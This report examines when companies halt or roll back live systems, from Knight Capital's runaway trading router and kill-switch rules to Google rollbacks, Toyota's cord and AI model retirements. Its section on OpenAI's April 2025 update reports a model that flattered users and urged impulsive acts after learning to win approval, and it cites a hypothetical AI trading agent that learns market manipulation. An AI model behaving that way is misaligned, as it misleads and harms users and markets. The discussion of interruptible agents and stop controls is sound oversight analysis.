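Lai found few stories of people moving to other services, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Some users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so a rival's chatbot could not replace it. These users have a strong reason to protest but little reason to leave, so a firm that predicts cancellations from the number of complaints could badly overestimate its losses. It could also underestimate its losses from a change that bores people. Users whom Meta moved to a chronological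 feed in 2020 spent about a fifth less time there, and a manager would find that loss only in the usage records.

### What Instagram and Facebook reversed

Instagram partly gave in to a protest in July 2022. It was testing a version of its app that opened to full-screen photos and videos, and was showing all users more recommended posts from accounts they didn't follow. Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of its most prominent users, shared a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". That week, Instagram said it would phase out the full-screen test within two weeks and temporarily show fewer recommendations.

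Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the decision in Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, saying that people disliked the full-screen design and "the usage data isn't great". Users had also complained about the growth of video, but Instagram kept promoting it because time spent watching Reels had grown by 30% in the latest quarter. Mosseri expected to increase recommendations again once they improved. The day before the announcement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the recommended share of the feed would roughly double by the end of 2023.

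The protest clearly affected the timing, but Instagram might have dropped the full-screen design anyway, given the poor usage data. The rollback was also easy because only a small percentage of users had the new design. Platformer describes a case where complaints and usage data conflicted. When Facebook introduced its News Feed, users criticised it heavily but spent much more time on the site, and Facebook kept it.

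Facebook's split-feed test shows that users can ask for a change and then dislike it. After people said they wanted to see more from friends and family, Facebook moved posts from businesses, celebrities and media outlets into a separate feed in six countries, including Bolivia, Serbia and Sri Lanka. Vanian (2018) reports in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* that the company ended the test on 1 March 2018. In surveys, people were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and the second feed hadn't helped them connect with friends. Facebook was responding more to this research than to a protest, and it did not give up its aim. It had already begun showing more posts from friends, and fewer from businesses and media, in the ordinary feed.

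In all these cases users preferred roughly what they already had, whatever its merits. The version of Instagram that its critics wanted back already ranked its feed. OpenAI's users soon grew attached to GPT-4o's successors as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. A user then started a forum thread called *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT* and asked that future models preserve the way GPT-5.1 behaved.

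Users' expectations can therefore help or hinder a rollback, depending on when it comes. A firm that restores the old version within days will please people who miss it. After a year, many of them will be used to the new version, and newer users will never have seen the old one, so a rollback could start another protest.

### Retirement dates and the developers who depend on them

AI companies withdraw models so often that they publish schedules for it. OpenAI's API schedule promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI names a recommended replacement for each model and advises developers to run typical requests through both before they switch. The notice that users and developers have received varies a great deal:

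| Model | Where the company withdrew it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT | None |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | ChatGPT | 15 days |
| GPT-4.1, 2026 | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | 25 days |
| Three Claude 3 models, 2025 | Anthropic's services | About two months |
| GPT-4o, January 2027 | OpenAI's API | Three months |
| GPT-5, December 2026 | OpenAI's API | Six months |

Advance notice makes a withdrawal less disruptive for everyone because users can switch gradually, but it doesn't remove their attachment to the old model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that about 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco, and argues that AI companies should give users at least several months' notice.

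Developers have a different problem from people who miss a chatbot's personality, because their own customers depend on the model's output. One developer explains in a forum post, *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, that games, simulations and workflow software need a model that is fast, literal and predictable. Newer models that reason before they answer can be more capable but too slow. Another developer, in *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest*, offered to pay more to keep the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. A third, in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, compared the loss to Fender taking away a musician's vintage guitar because a new one had scored better on benchmarks.

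These posts come from people with complaints, since developers who switched without trouble had little reason to write. But the burden they describe is real, because a developer may have spent months adjusting prompts and checks to one model's behavior and must test all of them again with its replacement.

The developers' protests don't seem to have changed the schedule much. OpenAI removed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February 2026. Wu notes that OpenAI has not offered developers a dated copy of that version, and that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. Developers can therefore only approximate the version that ChatGPT users lost.

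On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down those older copies on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six. A user on OpenAI's developer forum objected that this was "without required notice". OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule gives no such reason for GPT-4o. If a published notice period is only a policy, a customer who needs the full six months would be safer with a contract that guarantees them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

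Companies that build on a model can also withdraw it before its maker does. In *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), GitHub gave Copilot users until 1 June to move to GPT-5.5, more than seven months before OpenAI was due to shut down GPT-4.1 in its API. Some business customers could not switch until their administrators enabled a replacement.

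## Kill switches and halts in automated trading

Few investors know which algorithm handled their order, so a trading firm can stop one with little fear of protest. Regulators also require many of these firms to be able to stop their algorithms. When a trading program malfunctions, the firm responsible "typically can jump in and hit a kill switch", Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) wrote in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*. Their article was about Knight Capital, an American trading firm that had just failed for 45 minutes to stop a malfunctioning program.

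### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in the router. In 2005, engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked.

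In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, a working router would stop after ten purchases, but this one kept buying.

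Senior staff soon saw huge positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. Its monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the buildup came from.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders with the reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which the SEC found made the problem worse. Engineers often prefer to roll back first because they can do it before they understand a fault. At Knight, the old router code was unsafe because the flag's meaning had changed. A safe rollback would also have required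 Knight to stop sending the router orders with that flag, whereas a halt would have worked with any version of the code.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Its revenue for the previous quarter was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), whose headline gives the firm's first estimate of the loss.

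The cost of stopping can't explain the delay. Quarterly revenue of $289 million is about $4.6 million per trading day, assuming roughly 63 trading days in a quarter. If Knight had closed its entire business a minute after the market opened and lost the whole day's revenue, it would have given up about 1% of what it lost by continuing. Some clients might have left for good after such a closure, but a near-collapse was no more likely to keep them.

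### Did Knight have a kill switch?

Accounts of the day conflict. The common claim that Knight had no kill switch comes from Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a retelling for software engineers by someone who wasn't involved. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which draws partly on second- or third-hand accounts from insiders, reports that somebody flipped the kill switch at 10:15. It also describes ten servers and a faulty installation script, whereas the SEC found eight servers and a technician's omission.

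The SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled, are the best evidence, but they leave unclear whether a switch existed. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. But Knight did eventually stop sending the orders, so it evidently had some way to do it. One of its trading groups also had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much money, though the SEC doesn't say whether this was already in place in August 2012.

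Knight therefore always had the authority to switch off its router, but was too poorly prepared to do so in time. A written instruction to disconnect any router that trades more than customers ordered might have saved the firm hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What regulators require

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous, such as duplicates. They must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

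Knight's staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they met the rule. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

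The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the failure cost Knight, so fear of another such loss probably did more than the fine to change how firms behave. The rule focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach an exchange. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers should also have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

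EU rules explicitly require firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. It can then cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm doesn't need a single button connected to all its systems, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order immediately.

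Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because its orders were turning into completed trades. It needed to stop new orders from leaving. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms should add up the child orders and block any that would take the total above the parent order, a check that closely matches Knight's fault. In the example of the customer who wanted 1,000 shares, this check would stop the eleventh purchase. ESMA also expects firms to set "hard blocks", limits that traders can't override on their own.

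Exchanges can also intervene. In September 2012, four American exchange groups, including NYSE Euronext and Nasdaq, said they would introduce kill switches, according to Markets Media. One New York Stock Exchange proposal would have an exchange halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues in the EU to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so itself. This outside control addresses the problem Facebook's engineers had in 2021, when a network failure cut off their access to the network they needed to fix.

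### Pausing everyone at once

A kill switch stops one firm, while a circuit breaker pauses all trading in a share, or in the whole market, when prices move too far too fast. The US introduced market-wide breakers after the 1987 stock market crash. Regulators extended the idea in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described how an automatic five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract was enough for its price to stabilise and begin to recover.

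Regulators and exchanges responded with circuit breakers for single stocks and for the whole market, and with mandatory risk checks on orders (Flanagan, 2012, *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle*). The market-wide breakers later paused US share trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19.

A firm that stops trading alone loses business to its rivals, which is one of the main costs of stopping. Circuit breakers remove that cost by pausing the whole market. But they are a poor substitute for a firm's own controls because they respond to prices rather than to faults. Of the 154 shares affected by Knight's fault, the SEC identified 37 in which Knight did most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A breaker set at 10% would probably not have halted trading in most of the other 117.

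### Do firms test these controls?

The most direct recent evidence is the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many ran them on an internal server that no bad order could get past. Testing was weaker. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. In some cases, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls.

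The FCA's published findings don't mention kill switches, so they don't show whether firms test them. The follow-up appears to have been limited. In response to a freedom of information request, the regulator said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of progress from two firms and had requested no more data since the review.

ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls across the EU, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied and were "not always robust". In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm when they change its kill-switch logic or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

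In April 2026, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, said it would ask a number of firms for their annual validation reports in the third quarter, with AI and retesting among its priorities (*Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026)). To reduce paperwork, it also said firms don't have to include business continuity in the assessment, because a newer EU law on digital resilience covers it. The article on business continuity includes the policy on when to use the kill function, so the reports may show less about whether staff know when to use it than about whether it exists.

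### Halting an AI trader

Existing limits work on AI systems because they check the order rather than the reasoning behind it. A cap of 10,000 shares per order blocks an order for a million shares whether a person, a formula or a neural network produced it. *AI in Trading* (2026), published by the industry standards body FMSB, reports that these controls sit outside the AI and that human traders can still intervene. Most AI in trading does a limited job, such as forecasting prices or choosing a trading venue, inside a larger system.

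FMSB, an industry body, says that firms are not known to use generative AI in direct trading, though one of its examples has a language model turning news into trading signals several steps before any order. ESMA, the regulator, says that some firms already use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. The two accounts are compatible, but FMSB's is a little more reassuring. In the arrangement ESMA describes, a person may have no chance to stop a bad signal before it becomes a trade, so ESMA wants firms to consider such signals when they set their limits.

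Many firms buy algorithms from suppliers. ESMA expects the contracts to let firms suspend these algorithms without the supplier's consent or help. A company that builds its customer service on another firm's AI model could ask for the same right, though it would still need a replacement for the model.

In a separate report, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM says trading systems should always remain controllable. It also questions whether today's market infrastructure suits increasingly autonomous models, whose interactions could cause trouble even when each firm behaves sensibly.

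### Why trading firms stop more readily

Trading losses show up quickly and are measured in money, so a firm can compare its positions with its limits many times a second and have an automatic control act on the result. A former high-speed trader quoted in The Reformed Broker's *No Off Switch* said it would have been surprising for Knight's faulty trading to last even a minute or two, because "on these time scales, that is an eternity". Knight had the figures but had not connected them to an automatic control.

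The firm also bears most of the loss. Knight's shares had fallen 63% to $2.58 by the close on the day after the failure, and it needed $400 million of rescue financing to keep operating. Its trades affected other investors too, but some of them got better prices as a result. Under the earlier stopping rule, the firm's share of the harm is close to one, so stopping early is in its own interest.

When a trading firm halts, its clients can use a competitor. Knight competed for retail orders with Citadel, Citigroup and UBS, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), so a broker could send its customers' orders to another firm. An investor who wants 100 shares gets the same shares from any of them. Clients can therefore tolerate a short halt, but a firm that halts often could lose them.

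Share markets have traditionally closed every evening, so trading firms are used to stopping and restarting their systems. They can install or remove software while nobody is trading, whereas a global social network has no daily period when nobody is using it.

All of this applies best to algorithms that lose money, since one that makes money by harming others may never trigger a loss limit. FMSB gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that learns to place large orders and quickly cancel them, because this misleads other traders and helps it get its own orders filled. That would be market manipulation, but the firm would see only good results in its accounts. To catch it, the firm needs separate monitoring for prohibited patterns, and someone willing to stop a profitable system. Firms stop faulty algorithms easily, but this is weak evidence that they would readily stop harmful ones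 that earn money.

### What a halt leaves behind

A halt stops new trades but leaves the firm with the positions it has already built up. When Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These amounts roughly offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost Knight fairly little. But its own trading had moved the prices. If its buying pushed a $10 share up to $10.50, Knight would lose 50 cents on each share bought at that price when the price fell back. It would lose the same amount on a $10 share that its short selling had pushed down to $9.50, because it would have to buy the share back at $10. Its final loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion.

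A careless halt can create risk. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and its software is about to sell $50 million of futures to protect against a market fall. If the kill switch takes effect between the two steps, the firm holds the shares unprotected, and a 4% fall costs it $2 million. A firm therefore needs a way to reduce its positions while its main algorithms are off, which may mean a separate, simpler system or traders who can do it by hand.

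Halting a market maker can also worsen prices for investors. Market makers continuously offer to buy and sell, so investors can trade without waiting for each other. Suppose two market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares, one at $10.00 and the other at $9.99, and the next-best offers are for 1,000 shares each at $9.80 and $9.50. An investor selling 2,000 shares gets an average of just under $10 a share. If both market makers stop, the investor gets an average of $9.65, about 3.5% less.

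That lower price could then trigger other firms' loss limits. If those firms also stop, fewer buyers remain and the price falls further. FMSB describes a similar danger in a hypothetical case where two AI market makers for corporate bonds react to the same event and withdraw together. Stopping could be sensible for each firm and still harm the market.

ESMA recognises this problem and suggests that a firm with a single kill button should also have procedures for stopping gradually, to limit the risk of disorderly markets. EU rules also require market makers to have systems that can meet their trading commitments at all times, so they must prepare both to keep quoting prices and to stop at once. Circuit breakers help by giving buyers time to return, but investors who urgently need to sell have to wait.

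### What feeds and AI services have in common with trading

Social media platforms and AI services meet some of the conditions that make halting routine in trading:

| Condition | Automated trading | Social media feed | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shows quickly | Yes, if it is a loss for the firm | Technical faults do, but effects on users can take months | Technical faults do, but bad advice may go unnoticed |
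| The firm bears most of the harm | Usually | Often not | Depends on contracts and liability |
| Competitors pause too | Yes, under a circuit breaker | No, unless a law covers every platform | No, unless a law covers every provider |
| Customers can switch for a day | Usually easily | Partly, but their contacts and followers stay behind | Often, but developers may need to retest their products |

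An AI service that handles refunds for a shop is fairly similar to an automated trading system. If it normally pays out $20,000 an hour, the shop could block further refunds once the hourly total reaches $60,000 and ask a person to investigate. Like a trading limit, this control would operate outside the model and work even if no one understood why the model went wrong. The shop would bear the loss, and customers could wait an hour for their money.

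A social feed is less like a trading system, especially when it harms users while earning money. Its engineers can set limits on things they can count, such as how many people see a new account's posts in an hour. But if the feed slowly makes users more anxious, there is no running total of the harm as there is of a trading loss. The platform would have to choose a measure, and a level at which to act, before it could build an automatic stop.

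## Who may stop a live system

A platform without an automatic stop needs a person to decide when to act, and that person needs the clear guidance that Knight Capital's staff lacked. Google, Toyota and Amazon let the person who notices a fault act on it without waiting for a manager. This works well for outages and defective goods, but it is much harder to apply when a system harms people while its business figures look good. In those cases, the decision tends to move up to executives.

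### Rolling back before finding the cause

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have published guidance on handling outages. *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" when a release is bad, and *Effective Troubleshooting* advises ignoring the instinct to look for the cause first.

Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create new groups of servers on one of Google's cloud services for 6 hours and 40 minutes. By 9:56 a.m. the engineers had traced the fault to a corrupted software package, but they spent about two more hours on a tailored repair. Google later concluded that restoring every package to its last good version would have ended the problem by 10 a.m.

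During an incident, one person takes charge as *incident commander*. Google's *Managing Incidents* explains the role with an invented outage in which an engineer crashes the remaining servers by changing the system without telling the colleague leading the repair. Under Google's rules, the commander assigns roles, only the operations team may change the system, and everyone has full autonomy within their role. Executives get updates but don't approve each step. One Google team declares an incident if customers can see the outage, a second team has to help, or an hour's concentrated work hasn't solved the problem.

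Nobody should have to defend a rollback. Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that at Google "rollbacks are normal", and that no one will question one as long as the engineer describes the problem. People at other companies don't always share this attitude. When Visser, a reliability engineer, rolled back a website for the first time in its decade-long history, colleagues were outraged, mainly because their own changes would have to wait a week. Hilton recommends rolling back every few weeks even when nothing is wrong, which tests the procedure and presumably gets colleagues used to it.

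Restoring old code made Knight's fault worse because the meaning of a setting attached to each order had changed. Hilton offers a remedy for a similar problem, which arises when a new feature needs an extra database column. Engineers first release an intermediate version that behaves like the old one but tolerates the new column, then add the column, and finally release the feature. If the feature fails, they can return to the intermediate version and leave the database alone.

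Software design also affects how many people must agree to a stop. Google's *On-Call* points out that if engineers can turn off one feature without affecting another, they don't need the consent of the managers responsible for the other.

Engineers who are free to act can still do damage. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when engineers tried a risky way to reduce server load and set off a chain of further failures. Walcer and colleagues recommend taking bigger risks only for more serious outages.

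Firms also need a rule for restarting a system they have stopped. On 22 May 2017, a Google developer noticed that the company's smart speakers were fetching data 48 times a day instead of once, and paused a software release that had reached 25% of users. The team blamed a known bug, raised the speakers' data limit and resumed the release. It reached every device on 3 June, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. The developer was free to stop the release, but nobody had to show that the fault was fixed before the release resumed.

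Google's *error budgets* set in advance how many failures a service may have before its team must halt releases. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a service to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that number, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Only disagreements about the calculation or the response go to the chief technology officer.

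The freeze blocks new versions but leaves the current one running. Like Uber's automatic rollbacks, it responds only to technical faults, so posts that make people miserable don't count against a feed's error budget.

### A cord that any worker can pull

The best-known stop control for ordinary workers is the cord along Toyota's production lines. When a worker pulls it, a board shows the workstation's number and a team leader comes to help. According to Toyota UK, the line pauses only if the two can't solve the problem before the car leaves that station. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that the line keeps running to a fixed position, which gives the supervisor time and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop.

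When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the line stops after a short delay unless managers intervene. In most companies, when a worker reports a problem, the system keeps running until a manager decides to stop it.

Amazon adapted the cord to suspend sales of defective products. *Marc Onetto on his experience with Jidoka at GE and Amazon* (2017) describes how it worked when Onetto ran the company's operations and customer service. If a customer reported a defect and the computer showed that another customer had already reported it, the service agent could suspend sales of the item without asking management. In the first case, a customer who ordered headphones received a hard disk because the supplier had swapped the barcodes on two similar boxes. Relabeling all the boxes took a week. Onetto reviewed every suspension that lasted more than two weeks, so an agent's decision couldn't keep a product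 off sale indefinitely.

Fewer than 2.5% of the suspensions were unnecessary. Under the earlier stopping rule, a firm that bears all the harm should stop once the harm exceeds the cost of stopping by about 2%, if the alarm is right 98% of the time. If the alarm is right only 30% of the time, the harm has to be more than three times the cost. Amazon could trust its agents partly because a second complaint made each alarm reliable.

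These figures come from the executive who introduced the system, and estimates of its benefits vary. McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce* puts the benefit at tens of thousands of defects avoided per year, while slides from the Lean Enterprise Institute (2021) put it at hundreds of thousands of bad customer experiences avoided.

Each suspension was also small, since Amazon lost sales of only one item among a huge number and the agent offered the customer a replacement. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, was keen on the idea and unworried about lost sales. He might have felt differently about letting an agent suspend the whole recommendation system. The McKinsey article describes software as the unsolved case, because engineers had found no way to halt work when a defect appeared during development and were leaving customers to find the faults.

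### OpenAI's flattering update

Outages are obvious, and ending them usually protects revenue. Neither was true of the fault OpenAI introduced in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release a model update that proved sycophantic. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.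 The company released the update because of the positive test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The numbers were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals and also used them as one of the measures in its trials with users. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally score well on that measure. The testers' unease was the only reported evidence against the release, and no rule made it grounds for blocking a launch.

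OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, a day after it started, and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model's flattery was a problem. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce it quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman wrote on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

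The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took the first three to discover the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so that was long enough to affect many conversations.

OpenAI's rollback shows that a firm can withdraw a version that scored well with users. But this was an easy case, because the old version was only days out of date, the backlash was public, and there was little sign that going back would cost much. A model that flattered people more subtly might have kept its good ratings for months without any backlash.

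OpenAI then changed its rules, and now treats behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the trial results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. These changes strengthen the position of people who object before a launch, but the rules don't specify how much harm a released model would have to cause before OpenAI withdraws it, or who would decide.

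### Facebook's arguments over ranking

Facebook had a similar conflict that went on for years. In January 2018 it changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Drawing on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports that the internal scoring system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and they did. But tests that August showed that the change had slowed a worrying decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

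Staff soon warned that the change was also making posts on Facebook angrier. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that the most divisive posts were doing best. One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking and the party's figure was its own estimate, so neither is strong evidence of how large the effect was. But Facebook's data scientists also concluded that misinformation and "toxicity" were unusually common in reshared posts.

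They proposed several fixes, including removing *downstream MSI*, a boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In a made-up example, a family photo earns 6 points from a user's own expected reactions and 1 from those of people further down the chain, while an angry political post earns 4 and 8. The political post ranks higher with the boost, 12 to 7, but removing it puts the photo ahead, 6 to 4.

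In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other posts. According to her notes, he was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition was almost bound to favour the existing ranking. The boost existed to increase comments and shares, so removing it would probably lower MSI even if the change worked as Stepanov's team hoped. Facebook had set a limit in advance on how far the remedy could lower MSI, but not on how much harm the ranking could do.

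Facebook's engineers had been able all along to make its algorithm rely less on engagement. In 2018, Zuckerberg had accepted a fall in the time users spent on Facebook when he thought it served the company's longer-term interests. In August 2021, well over a year after the meeting with Stepanov, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

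Facebook disputes the wider accusation. A spokesman said that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, which research showed had been growing for decades. Backstrom added that people will exploit any algorithm to some extent, and that a dedicated team works to limit this. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't explain why concern about engagement should have been enough to block the proposed fix.

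Some employees said that Facebook dropped its emergency measures around the 2020 election for the sake of growth. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the temporary measures were only a small part of a strategy designed to last through the inauguration.

If so, Facebook did not abandon a permanent policy. But the planned end date meant that a measure would lapse unless the staff who wanted to keep it persuaded executives to extend it. If a measure had instead lapsed when reports of harmful posts fell below an agreed level, the people who wanted to end it would have had to make the case.

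### Giving someone a reason to stop

The same person can be quick to stop one system and slow to stop another, depending on what they have to answer for:

| Case | Who could act | What counted most in the decision | Trigger fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release at Google | The releasing team | Working service for users | A fault, found or reasonably suspected |
| Defective product at Amazon | A customer-service agent | Customers' complaints | A second report of the same defect |
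| Flattering model at OpenAI | The company's decision-makers | Users' approval at launch, the model's behaviour afterwards | None for sycophancy |
| Downstream MSI at Facebook | Zuckerberg | Engagement | A limit on lost engagement |

At Facebook, giving the decision to someone lower in the hierarchy would not have been enough, because a ranking engineer whose bonus depended on MSI would have had the same reason as Zuckerberg to keep the boost. Stepanov's team was responsible for content quality, but it could only make proposals.

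A platform could combine Google's error budget with Toyota's default. For example, it could ask 10,000 randomly chosen users each week whether a post they had just seen was harmful, and set a limit of 4% on the share who say yes. If the share stayed above 4.5% for four weeks, which is too high to be chance in a sample of that size, the quality team would restore the previous ranking weights by default. The chief executive could overrule the team only by giving written reasons before the four weeks were up.

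The chief executive could still overrule every rollback or abolish the rule, though either action would leave a record for the board or a regulator. Choosing what to measure is harder. Users liked OpenAI's flattering model at first, so a user survey could miss harm caused by features people enjoy. The platform would also have to account for outside events, since a war can fill any feed with distressing posts.

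### Who can interrupt an AI agent?

Some firms now let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, change live services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google manages agents that deal with outages. It defines levels of autonomy from 0, where people do everything, to 4, where an agent handles a whole incident. At level 2, an agent can investigate a fault but can repair it only after a person approves the plan. At level 3, it acts without approval in well-defined situations, and staff often just receive a notification.

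From level 3 upwards, engineers can stop an action only by interrupting it, not by withholding consent, so Google requires every agent action to be "highly interruptible" and limits how fast agents can act. To divert traffic from a group of servers, its agents must send the request through software that checks whether the remaining servers have enough capacity. Like a trading firm's order limits, this check operates outside the AI.

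Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, and want engineers to concentrate on designing safeguards. Yet Google's earlier guidance warns that skill in managing incidents "atrophies quickly" without constant use. An engineer might keep the authority to interrupt an agent but hesitate to use it because they no longer know how to finish the repair. The paper describes one exceptionally well-resourced company's design, so it is weak evidence of who can halt agents at other companies.

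The EU's AI Act will require makers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing a system can safely halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems will have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

These rules don't apply yet because an amendment delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Ordinary social media feeds are not on the high-risk list, so the Act would not have required a stop button for Stepanov's team.

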